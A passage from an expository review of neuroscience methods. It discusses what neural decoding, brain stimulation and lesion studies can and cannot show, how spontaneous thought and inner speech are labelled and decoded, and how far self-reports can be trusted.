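Ritchie and colleagues dispute the fourth premise. They accept the first two and, for the sake of argument, a link between information and representation like the one in the third. The fourth premise is reasonably plausible because a neuron works somewhat like a linear decoder. It receives signals through synapses of different strengths and, roughly speaking, adds them up. If a weighted sum of a region's activity distinguishes dogs from houses, a single neuron further along could in principle make the same distinction. Researchers trust more powerful, non-linear decoders less for this purpose, because these can extract information that the brain would need much more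 processing to use.

A linear decoder will exploit any difference in the data that helps, whether or not the brain uses it. The best evidence comes from the visual cortex, where researchers can check decoders against recordings from single neurons. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle sit together in columns, which are narrower than a typical voxel. Decoders can still identify the angle of a striped pattern from fMRI, and researchers disagree about why. Some voxels may happen to contain slightly more columns for one angle than for others, or the decoder may rely on larger-scale biases in the brain's map of the visual field or on responses to the pattern's edges. The decoder may therefore get the angle right from something other than the columns that represent it.

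The dictum fails even when restricted to the regions where decoding works best. Most neurons in an area called V5 respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study that decoded motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from V5. A failure to decode information from a region doesn't reliably show that the information is absent, either. In macaques, single neurons in some face-responsive areas clearly distinguish one individual's face from another's, but an fMRI decoder couldn't do so in the same areas.

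The fourth premise has a more basic problem when the data come from fMRI, because no neuron receives voxels as input. A decoder may add up blood oxygenation at thousands of places whose neurons have no common target in the brain. The premise is more plausible for recordings from individual neurons, especially if the decoder also works on new examples. (The decoder trained on the eye would fail if the sums were shown in another font or read aloud.) Even then, linear decoding shows only that the brain could easily use the information.

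Nor do a decoder's weights show where the information is. Weiskopf describes a case in which a region with no information gets twice the weight of a region that has some. Suppose the first region's signal is *s* + 2*n*, where *s* depends on the content and *n* is noise, and the second region's signal is just *n*. The best decoder computes

(*s* + 2*n*) − 2 × *n* = *s*

The decoder gives the second region a weight of −2 only to cancel the noise. A map of the weights would make that region look more important than the first.

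In *What Decoding Can’t Do*, Weiskopf mentions a study that decoded the processing of rewards from 30% of all voxels, spread over nearly every major part of the brain. As with activity in the insula, such a common result is weak evidence. Successful decoding from a given voxel could at most roughly triple the probability that it really processes rewards, so it is not strong evidence, contrary to the dictum.

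### Decoding a binary code with decimal digits

Even if a region does represent numbers, decoding may give the wrong idea of the code it uses. A simulation with numbers shows that an encoding model can predict brain activity from a set of features even when the brain doesn't represent things in terms of those features, although researchers often conclude from such predictions that it does.

The simulated brain region has 17 voxels and stores every number from 0 to 99,999 in binary, with one binary digit in each voxel. It stores 36, for example, as 00000000000100100. The encoding model knows nothing about binary and describes each number by its five decimal digits, so 36 is 0, 0, 0, 3, 6. For each voxel, it fits a weighted sum:

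predicted activity = *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄ + *w*₅*d*₅

Here the *d*s are the decimal digits, and *b* and the *w*s are constants that the model learns from 90% of the numbers. The test uses the other 10,000. For each of these, the model predicts the activity of all 17 voxels, and the program compares the prediction with the true patterns for all the test numbers. On average, the right number matched better than about 70% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing.

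This works because the two codes are related. The leftmost voxel is on for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so it is always on if the first decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9 and always off if it is 5 or less. A weighted sum of the decimal digits can capture most of that. The rightmost voxel is on for odd numbers, and a weighted sum hardly helps to predict it, because odd and even digits alternate and a single weight can't capture that pattern.

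The simulation shows that features can predict activity in a region that doesn't use them. It isn't evidence of how real brains store numbers. But a researcher trying to find out how the brain adds would be misled if they concluded from such predictions that this region used decimal digits. They would search it during 36 + 59 for a carry from the units column that never happens.

A defender of encoding models could reply that 70% is a mediocre score. When the simulated region uses decimal digits written as other symbols, the same procedure identifies every number correctly, so accuracy can help distinguish codes. But noise in real scans lowers even the right code's score, so researchers have to estimate the highest score possible with that noise and compare each code's score with it. This can show that one code fits better than another, but only among the codes they have tested.

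### Predicting what people do

A more direct way to test whether the brain uses some information is to see whether that information predicts behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues describe an early example in which volunteers had to distinguish between shapes. Decoders could identify the category of shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a later stage of the visual system. Decoding from the early areas worked whether or not the volunteer answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only when the volunteer was right, which suggests that the answer depended on information there.

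Ritchie and colleagues still don't think a correlation with behaviour is enough. A region's activity may predict people's answers because it feeds into another region, which converts the information into a form the brain can use for the decision. They prefer to predict behaviour from a psychological model of how people decide. One such model assumes that people are slow when the evidence is close to the borderline between two answers. A linear decoder also has a borderline, so if the brain decides in a similar way, people should respond more slowly to pictures that evoke brain activity close to it. *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics* describes two experiments, one with fMRI and one with MEG, that tested this prediction on people deciding whether objects were animate.

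In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) applied the same test across the visual system. They used scans of 15 people looking at 92 pictures and 15 people looking at another 118. For each voxel, they trained a linear decoder on the small ball of voxels around it and measured how far the activity evoked by each picture was from the decoder's decision boundary. They then checked whether these distances predicted how quickly other people, recruited online, sorted the same pictures.

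| Distinction | Voxels where decoding worked | Voxels where distance predicted speed | Pictures for which it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first set) | 11,745 | 6,410 | Animate |
| Animate or inanimate (second set) | 8,824 | 2,015 | Animate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 | Faces |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 | None |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 154 | Not food |

Decoders could distinguish animate from inanimate objects throughout the ventral visual stream, which runs from the back of the brain along its underside. The link with speed was strongest towards the front of this stream. In the second set of scans, which covered the whole brain, decoding also worked in the prefrontal cortex, but Grootswagers and colleagues found no sign that distance predicted speed there.

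The brain may still use the information that can be decoded elsewhere. For inanimate objects, distance didn't predict speed in any voxel, yet people sorted those objects too, so they must have used some information. They may have looked for signs of life and answered "inanimate" when they found too few. The brain may also combine information over areas larger than the small balls of voxels, or in a way that a linear decoder can't copy. The people in the scanner weren't sorting the pictures, so regions that become involved only when someone has to decide could easily have been missed.

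A positive result also doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. If colourful objects are easier both to recognise and to decode, neural distance will predict reaction time even in a region that plays no part in the decision. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier experiments hadn't controlled for shape. They chose pictures in which shape and animacy varied independently, and reaction times still correlated with distances in the brain data. That makes shape a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out many other features. Grootswagers and colleagues claim only that the information is in a suitable form for the brain to use, and say the critical test would be to interfere with it.

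### Prediction at the expense of explanation

Weiskopf worries more broadly that decoding is encouraging neuroscientists to settle for prediction. Decoding uses techniques from machine learning, which engineers usually judge by how well they predict new data. Weiskopf quotes several researchers who want neuroscience and psychology to adopt that standard. Two of them suggest that psychologists should, at least some of the time, set aside their preoccupation with underlying causes. Researchers in a growing field called neuroforecasting have used activity in smokers' brains to predict how well anti-smoking campaigns will work in the wider population.

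Successful decoding can leave a brain region's function unclear, as an experiment on arithmetic shows. Knops and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish leftward from rightward eye movements with about 70% accuracy, using activity in part of the parietal lobe. They then applied it, unchanged, to scans of the same people doing sums. It classified 61% of additions and 51% of subtractions as rightward, a difference of only ten percentage points. Knops and colleagues concluded that the region takes part in the computations behind both eye movements and arithmetic. Weiskopf objects that this leaves the region's function as unclear as before, since it might help with some step in mental addition or do something more general that both tasks require.

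The best answer to Weiskopf is that making predictions helps people test their explanations. Psychology has a poor record of predicting anything outside the data a theory was built on, while a decoder has to work on scans that weren't used to train it. Decoding can also rule out explanations. Haxby and colleagues' results, for example, ruled out the idea that only the areas that respond most to faces contain information about faces.

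Weiskopf accepts much of this, and suggests using decoding to find regions worth investigating and to establish facts that a later explanation must account for. It is harder to say whether neuroscientists are giving up on explanation, since Weiskopf's evidence is a few position papers and the rise of neuroforecasting, and Weiskopf admits that the size of the shift is hard to measure. The objection applies most strongly to studies that stop once the decoder works.

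### Stimulating the brain

The most direct causal evidence in people comes from patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes in their brains to locate the source of the seizures, and doctors then pass a small current through one site after another to learn what the tissue does before removing any of it.

Stimulating face-responsive cortex can change how a face looks. One patient in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) said, "You just turned into somebody else. Your face metamorphosed," and added that the nose had sagged and moved to the left. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* covers 52 sites in and around the fusiform face area, 24 of which responded selectively to faces. Patients looked at a face while the researchers switched on a real or a sham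 current. Faces looked distorted only with the real current, and only when it was applied at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had little time at the bedside and limited equipment.

*Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition* describes other patients who suddenly became unable to recognise whose face they were looking at. Together, these cases provide much stronger evidence than decoding does that the activity matters for seeing faces. But they don't show that the processing takes place at the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that, in the one patient studied, stimulating any of four face regions reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, including some on the other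 side of the brain.

Fox and colleagues also mapped the effects of stimulation across the whole cortex. They used data from the neurologist Josef Parvizi, who tested 1,537 sites in 67 patients at Stanford over ten years. He started with a weak current and increased it until the patient noticed something or the current reached the safe limit. Patients noticed a change at 573 sites, or 37%, and the rate depended heavily on the brain network stimulated.

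| Network | Sites tested | Sites with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and movement | 291 | 55% |
| Vision | 182 | 52% |
| Salience (noticing important events) | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention (directing attention) | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal (controlling tasks) | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic (emotion and memory) | 195 | 24% |
| Default mode | 419 | 21% |

In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, and patients described flickering lights and a blue and silver star. In the touch and movement network, 89% were movements or bodily sensations. One patient had an urge to squeeze their fingers, which then closed by themselves. Effects in the limbic and default mode networks were rarer and more varied, and included emotions and memories. Suggestion can't explain much of this, because patients reported an effect in only 11 of 116 sham trials, and five of those came from one patient.

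The strongest current Parvizi used at the silent sites averaged 6.5 milliamps, while sites with an effect needed only 4.7 on average, so the silence wasn't simply due to too little current. Fox and colleagues suggest that in networks far from the senses, a single neuron responds to complicated combinations of things, so a noticeable change would require altering many neurons in a particular pattern. An electrode can't do that because it excites all the tissue around it at once.

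Silent sites may still matter for thinking. The patients were generally resting during the tests, and someone who isn't adding won't notice if the current disrupts the part of the brain that carries digits. Fox and colleagues also had to rely on patients' own reports to detect effects other than visible ones such as movements.

### Silencing a region suddenly or for good

A brain region can be necessary for a task without doing any of the work itself, like the plug of a cash register. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes an example in zebra finches, songbirds whose males learn a courtship song and repeat it almost identically for life.

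A brain area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of a bird's song. Otchy and colleagues injected five birds with a drug that temporarily silenced Nif on both sides of the brain. The birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song sounded like the babbling of a young bird just starting to learn. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect. By the usual reasoning, Nif helps to produce the song.

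The team then destroyed Nif permanently in five birds. When these birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. They can't have relearned the song by practising, because they hadn't sung in between.

To find out what happened during those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where this worked, HVC's activity dropped sharply, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. Activity between songs recovered within hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. Otchy and colleagues think HVC's neurons lost a source of excitation and gradually became more sensitive to make up for it. If so, the drug ruined the song because HVC had no time to adjust. A computer model of HVC recovered in a similar way, though other explanations are possible.

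Otchy and colleagues call a role like Nif's permissive, meaning that a behaviour may need a region's activity at the time even if the region supplies none of the essential information. A region that does supply such information has an instructive role. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports a later experiment that fits a permissive role. The researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for a fifth of a second while four birds sang. The song didn't measurably change, although it should have changed at that moment if Nif were supplying the notes one by one.

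The same thing happened in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted this skill, but one of the rats later lost the same area permanently and performed as well as ever when the team tested it ten days afterwards.

Permanent lesions can be misleading. *Methods matter* describes two areas of the primate brain that can each trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that loses one area has trouble making these movements only for a while, because the other area can take over, but the problem lasts if it loses both. Someone who studied one lesion at a time might conclude that neither area was important.

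Recovery can also take a long time. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. This severely disrupted the song for one to three months. The song then returned almost to its original form, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. Anyone who first tested the song after four months would have found nothing wrong with it, and might have wrongly concluded that those neurons didn't matter to it.

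### A ladder of claims

Researchers might make four claims about a signal in the brain, each harder to establish than the last. The table applies them to a region that might handle the carry in 36 + 59.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A decoder distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one | The decoder may be detecting effort, or the shapes of the digits |
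| The brain uses it | On sums with a carry, the signal is weaker when people forget to carry | The brain may use a related signal somewhere else |
| Removing it changes behaviour | Silencing the region makes people worse at sums with a carry | The silencing may have disrupted another region |
| Its operation is known | Researchers can say what the region does with its input, and correctly predict the errors that a specific change will cause | A different operation may predict the same errors |

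One of the middle two claims can be true without the other. Silencing Nif changed the song even though HVC could produce it without any information from Nif. In the eye-movement system, an animal may normally use an area but still manage without it.

The fourth claim requires much more specific predictions than the third. If a region holds the carried 1 and nothing else, silencing it should turn 95 into 85 and leave 36 + 52 = 88 unaffected. Slower answers, or wrong answers scattered across the eighties and nineties, would suggest that the silencing had disrupted attention or digit reading instead. This prediction applies only to people who carry. Someone who works out 36 + 60 − 1 doesn't, so the experimenter would first have to find out which method each person uses, most easily by asking them.

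## Unprompted thought and the need for self-report

In the decoding experiments so far, researchers chose what people would see, hear or imagine. But people spend much of their lives thinking about things nobody asked them to think about, such as an argument or what to have for dinner. Researchers can easily scan someone's brain during such thoughts, but they have trouble finding out what the thoughts were.

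### The labelling problem

A decoder learns from recordings of brain activity, each paired with a label for what the person was seeing, hearing or thinking at the time. When a volunteer's mind drifts from the task to a job interview, only the volunteer can supply the label, and asking for it interrupts the thought.

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, describe a circular problem. Researchers would need a mind-reading device to know exactly what someone was silently saying to themselves at a given moment, but they would need many recordings that were already correctly labeled to build one.

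Researchers can let people think freely and ask afterwards, but this leaves the timing uncertain. Someone who truthfully reports having thought "I like bananas" may have thought it 0.4 or 1.5 seconds earlier, and the informative patterns in EEG last only tens of milliseconds. Alternatively, researchers can tell people what to say silently and when. This fixes the timing, but the recording then includes the brain's response to the instruction. Either way, nobody can check whether the person did the task. Silently repeating a word is boring, so volunteers may stop trying, and the recordings don't show when they do.

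Recordings from outside the skull have given poor results. For *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) used EEG and MEG to record many repetitions of inner speech from a few people, with mostly negative results. Marquardt and colleagues cite figures from a later paper by Csaky's team, which used a vocabulary of five words. Decoders identified the word 30% to 40% of the time when people read it silently, compared with 20% for guessing. When people said the words in their heads, the decoders did no better than guessing.

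Marquardt and colleagues therefore collected data on silent reading instead. One person read about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories, one word at a time, during 49 hours of EEG recording. The labels were accurate because a computer displayed every word, and comprehension questions helped check that the reader was paying attention. The decoder extracted some information about individual words and was still improving as the team added data. But nobody knows whether a decoder trained this way would work on a person's inner monologue.

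Training a decoder may not require labelled thoughts. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) presents a method that maps brain activity during imagined speech onto activity during listening, without labels for the imagined speech. Researchers would still need labels to test the decoder.

The accuracy of the labels also limits what a test can show. Suppose people report whether they were talking to themselves, and 20% of their reports are wrong at random. A perfect decoder would agree with the reports only 80% of the time and would look mediocre. If people instead regularly mistake some other kind of thought for inner speech, a decoder trained on their reports could learn to make the same mistake, and would then score higher than a decoder that was always right.

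### Thought sampling in the scanner

Researchers usually get labels for unprompted thoughts by interrupting people at unpredictable moments and asking what was on their minds. This is called experience sampling, or thought sampling. Before researchers used it during brain scans, they mostly inferred mind-wandering, for example by comparing easy tasks with hard ones and assuming that people's minds wander more during the easy ones. Scans of people at rest required even more guesswork. *What goes on in the resting-state?* notes that researchers' descriptions of the experience of rest have varied widely.

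Christoff, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Experience sampling during fMRI reveals default network and executive system contributions*, scanned 15 people doing a dull task in which they had to respond to most items and hold back on rare targets. About once a minute, the researchers asked them whether their attention had just been on the task and whether they had been aware of where it was. Each person answered 96 of these probes on seven-point scales, and the team examined the ten seconds of brain activity before each one.

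People reported being off task at 43% of the probes. The default mode network was more active in the seconds before those reports than before on-task reports. Parts of the frontal lobe that usually become active during demanding tasks were also more active, though many researchers had expected them to quieten when the mind wanders. Both sets of regions were most active when people hadn't noticed that their minds had wandered.

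The task provided a partial check on the reports, because people made more errors just before saying they had been off task. The maps are less secure, because Christoff and colleagues used a threshold of *p* < 0.005 for clusters of more than five voxels, which offers little protection against false positives like those in the dead salmon scan. The link between off-task thought and the default mode network has held up reasonably well since, though not in every study.

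Newer work has collected far more reports from each person. For *Individual variability in neural representations of mind-wandering*, Kucyi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) obtained between 256 and 318 usable ratings of mind-wandering from each of three people, over five scanning sessions. In two of the people, activity in one part of the default mode network correlated with the ratings at about 0.4. In the third, the correlation was only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

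The team also tried to predict each rating from how activity in different regions rose and fell together. When models were trained and tested on the same person, their predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.33, 0.19 and 0.36, so even the best explained only about 13% of the variation. Models trained on one person and tested on another worked for three of the six pairings. Two earlier models built from larger groups did worse, with one working for only one of the three people and the other for none.

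These differences might mean that people's brains produce mind-wandering in different ways, or that the three people were thinking about different kinds of things. In one person, mind-wandering was most strongly associated with a network that includes language regions, and this person reported a relatively high proportion of thoughts involving sounds and words.

Studies usually ask volunteers about their experience at random times and then examine the brain activity. In *Real-time fMRI-triggered experience sampling*, Bounyarith, Braun and Kucyi (2026) instead analysed the scan as it came in and asked when activity rose in a chosen region. The volunteers believed the timing was random. The team had published two predictions in advance. One was that people would be paying less attention to the outside world when activity had risen in the rear part of the default mode network. The data supported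 this, but the difference was only 0.30 points on a nine-point scale. The other prediction, that people would feel more aroused after a rise in part of the insula, failed.

This is good evidence that the default mode network is linked to turning attention inwards. But the 0.30-point difference is an average over 1,429 interruptions, and is far too small to show whether a particular person was daydreaming at a particular moment.

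Knowing that someone is daydreaming doesn't reveal what they are daydreaming about. Some researchers ask people for more detail. *Mapping patterns of thought onto brain activity during movie-watching* describes a method in which people rate many features of a thought from 1 to 10, though two very different thoughts can still have identical ratings.

### Inner speech on demand and inner speech caught by chance

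If decoders have to learn from instructed thoughts, it matters whether instructed and spontaneous thoughts produce similar brain activity. *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* (Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in five people. In the first scan, the volunteers followed prompts such as "to say 'elephant'", imagining each one for seven seconds.

The volunteers then learned to describe their own experience. Over at least four days of ordinary life, they carried a beeper that went off six times a day, and after each beep they noted what had been in their mind when it sounded. They later went through the notes with interviewers, who tried to separate what each person had experienced from what they assumed they must have experienced. Each person then returned to the scanner for nine 25-minute sessions. Their only task was to note their experience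 at each of four beeps per session. The interviewers classified these experiences without seeing the brain data.

Of the 180 moments sampled in the scanner, 52 included inner speech, often alongside other experiences. One woman was picturing her hand breaking away from her father's when she was about 13, imagining how he must have felt, and saying to herself, "it's natural, she's growing up." For a cleaner comparison, the researchers picked out 20 moments when inner speech clearly dominated and 85 when it was clearly absent.

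| | Heschl's gyrus (hearing) | Left inferior frontal gyrus (speech production; includes Broca's area) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed inner speech, compared with looking at a cross | Less active | More active |
| Spontaneous inner speech, compared with moments without it | More active | No significant change |

The result for Heschl's gyrus is more convincing than the one for the frontal region. In all five people, activity in Heschl's gyrus fell during instructed speech and rose during spontaneous speech. Both the 20 moments and the 85 included a beep, so the region's response to sound can't explain the difference between them. In the frontal region, the team could easily have missed a real increase during spontaneous speech because they studied so few people. The increase during instructed speech may also reflect reading a prompt and following it.

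The reversal could have other explanations. The instructed speech consisted of single words, while the spontaneous speech was often in sentences, and the two comparisons used different baselines. Hurlburt and colleagues argue that these differences are unlikely to matter, since studies with longer instructed phrases have found activity similar to theirs. They suggest testing this more directly by catching a spontaneous sentence in one session and asking the person to say something similar in the next.

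If the reversal is real, a decoder trained on instructed inner speech might learn to treat low activity in Heschl's gyrus as a sign of inner speech. It would then misclassify spontaneous inner speech, which is accompanied by high activity there.

### Predicting the emotional tone of a thought

Kim, Lux and colleagues (2024), in *Brain decoding of spontaneous thought*, tried to make their training data as similar as possible to spontaneous thought. They interviewed 49 people about their lives and turned the interviews into stories. About a week later, each person lay in an fMRI scanner and read four stories about themselves and six that were the same for everyone. Afterwards they read the stories again and rated, moment by moment, how relevant the text was to them and how positive or negative it felt. The team trained a separate model to predict each of the two ratings from brain activity.

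The researchers then applied the models to people who weren't reading. The original 49 had also thought freely in the scanner, reporting a few words about their thoughts roughly every 50 seconds and rating those words later. Two new groups, of 90 and 60 people, had rested in the scanner and rated their thoughts once at the end. The table shows the correlation between the predictions and the ratings.

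| Test | People | Self-relevance | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading stories | 49 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Thinking freely | The same 49 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Resting, first new group | 90 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Resting, second new group | 60 | −0.09 | 0.32 |

A correlation of 0.32 means the model accounted for about 10% of the variation in self-relevance while people read. For free thinking, it accounted for about 0.25%. The resting results look better, but each person gave only one rating, so the results show which people had happier or more personal thoughts, not how one person's thoughts changed. The team also chose the last 14.3 seconds of the scan because that window gave the best predictions in the first new group.

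The second new group was a fairer test because the researchers kept the same window. The result for emotional tone held up and the result for self-relevance did not, although the team later found that self-relevance did better with a shorter window. Kim and colleagues say the results for free thinking and rest are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The finding on emotional tone is promising because it appeared in two separate groups, but it needs repeating.

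Even perfect predictions would leave most of the content unknown. "I passed my driving test" and "my sister has had her baby" are both personal and happy, so the models cannot distinguish them. For training, the team divided each scale into five levels, which gives only 25 combinations for everything a person might think about. A decoder of words could miss emotional tone, however. Kim and colleagues point out that two people thinking about their fathers may have had very different fathers.

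### Inner speech from electrodes in the brain

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. For *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded brain activity in four people who had lost most or all of their speech, three to the motor neurone disease ALS and one to a stroke. Surgeons had implanted two to six small grids of electrodes in each person's motor cortex, which controls movements, including those used in speech.

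The four volunteers tried to say seven short words aloud. They also mimed the words, imagined saying them, imagined hearing them, listened to them and read them silently. For three of the volunteers, a decoder could identify the word better than chance in every condition, using activity from a single brain area. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of activity as attempted speech, but weaker. For one woman, the decoder was right 98% of the time when she tried to speak and 73% of the time when she only imagined speaking, compared with 14% for guessing.

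Three of the volunteers then tried whole sentences. They read a sentence on a screen, waited for a signal and said it silently, while a decoder turned their brain activity into text in real time. A language model helped choose likely sequences of words. The team measured the word error rate, the number of words the decoder added, left out or got wrong as a percentage of the words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. For the two volunteers who also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%.

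The team still had a label for each sentence because they had put it on the screen. To get closer to private thought, Kunz and colleagues designed tasks that people might solve using inner speech, but did not tell them to use it.

In one task, a woman saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a few seconds before moving a joystick in those directions. The team guessed that she would silently repeat the words. Decoders identified each arrow's direction from activity in a speech area, at better than chance for all three positions. The signal might have come from planning the hand movements, so the team ran two more versions. The decoders could not detect direction when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she copied a drawing made of three lines, which required similar movements but was easier to remember as a picture.

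The team then told her to remember the arrows either in words or as a mental image, and decoding worked better when she used words. Decoders trained on her attempts to say the directions aloud also worked to some extent while she was silently remembering them. These results are strong evidence that she had been using inner speech in the original task. The effects were weaker in a second volunteer and appeared only after the signal to move.

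In another task, two volunteers counted the shapes of one kind in a grid of 100 coloured shapes, where the correct count was between 10 and 20. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise during each trial. On average, each number was 0.48 higher than the last for one person and 0.33 higher for the other, whereas a perfectly decoded count would rise by 1 each time. The language model treated every number separately, so it can't have supplied the rising order.

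Without the restriction to numbers, the decoder did much worse. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for one person and 2 for the other, although both had at least ten things to count. That was still more number words than it produced when the volunteers silently said ordinary sentences. Someone who didn't know the task would have had trouble telling from this output that the person was counting.

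Finally, the team asked the volunteers either to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation or their morning routine, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when the prompt called for verbal thought than when the volunteers tried to think of nothing. Most of the output was gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues decided not to publish it, partly to protect the volunteers' privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it matched what the volunteers had thought.

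That was a sensible decision, because readers would have found it hard not to take a plausible phrase as a real thought, even if the language model had produced it. The team could have checked the phrases by asking the volunteers what they had been thinking, but the result would then have depended on how well people can report their own thoughts.

The arrow and counting tasks partly solve the labelling problem because they limited what the volunteers were likely to be saying to themselves, even though the volunteers chose how to do them. A device meant for attempted speech could also pick up inner speech by accident, which is a practical privacy concern. The team found that a decoder can learn to ignore inner speech. They also tested a system that stayed off until the user silently said "chittychittybangbang", and it worked correctly in 79 of 80 trials.

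### How far to trust self-reports

The best-known attack on self-report is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

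In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Learning these pairs made them about twice as likely to give answers such as Tide. When asked why they had said Tide, they tended to say that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour much as an outside observer would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

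In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People who didn't notice usually gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

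These experiments mostly concern the causes of thoughts and choices. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred, but not why. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about the content of their minds, including what they are attending to and feeling. Someone who reports thinking about a job interview is therefore more likely to be right than someone who explains why the interview came to mind. Choice blindness makes this distinction a little less clear, because people also failed to notice that the face in front of them wasn't the one they had picked seconds earlier.

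Reports of content can go wrong in other ways. Before training, Hurlburt and colleagues' volunteers estimated that they talked to themselves 72% of the time on average, but the figure was 18% in samples from their daily lives. Hurlburt and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust general impressions and to ask trained people about single moments. They argue that a few people who report carefully can be more informative than many who don't, because errors average out across many people only if they are random.

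But the 18% also comes from self-report, and the same gap would appear if the interviews had taught people to doubt that they had been talking to themselves. The best evidence for the trained reports is that they matched differences in the auditory cortex that the interviewers hadn't seen, which would be unlikely if the reports bore no relation to what people experienced. This match helps check whether someone was talking silently, but not which words they used.

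Training or guidance may also help people report on their choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with switched photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail how they had chosen. People noticed the switch in 80% of these choices. This shows that careful questioning can improve memory of a choice, but not that the reasons people gave were the real ones, since someone can remember a face well without knowing what drew them to it.

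The method someone uses to add 36 and 59 falls between content and cause. If they think "6 and 9 is 15, carry the 1", each step is briefly in mind, so they can report the method by listing the steps in order. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended reports of this kind. They argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to, especially while still doing the task, but go wrong when researchers ask them to explain things they never attended to.

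On this view, Ashkenazi and Najjar's students were probably right much of the time about whether they had rounded or carried, particularly as they answered straight after each sum. They would have been less reliable about quick steps, and could not have usefully explained how their brains produced 15 from 6 and 9. So self-report can narrow down the method a person used, but it covers only the steps they noticed.

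### Patients who cannot report

Some patients can't report anything. After a severe brain injury, a person may be in a vegetative state, in which they sometimes open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Doctors test for awareness by asking the patient to do something, such as move a hand, so a patient who is aware but completely unable to move would fail.

In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a road accident. While she was in an fMRI scanner, they asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through the rooms of her house at others. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements. Imagining the house activated several others, including the part of the brain that responds to places. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

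Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically, without awareness. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until they told the patient to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word should fade quickly. Most researchers now accept a sustained response to such an instruction as good evidence that the patient understood it and chose to follow it.

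The method avoids the labelling problem because the researchers decide what the patient should think about. They can train or check it on healthy volunteers who follow the same instructions. They don't need the patient to confirm having imagined tennis, because the right activity would be very unlikely to appear repeatedly at the right times if the patient had ignored the instructions.

The same technique allows some patients to answer questions. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients, five of whom could produce the right activity on request. The researchers asked one of the five, a man, six simple questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his house for the other. His scans showed the correct answer to five questions and no clear activity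 for the sixth. Doctors had not been able to communicate with him at the bedside.

The scanner only had to distinguish two kinds of imagery, each with a meaning the researchers had assigned. It didn't read the name Alexander from this man's brain. The researchers could also check his answers with his family. This made the method a reliable way to get a self-report from someone who couldn't speak, but he could answer only yes or no.

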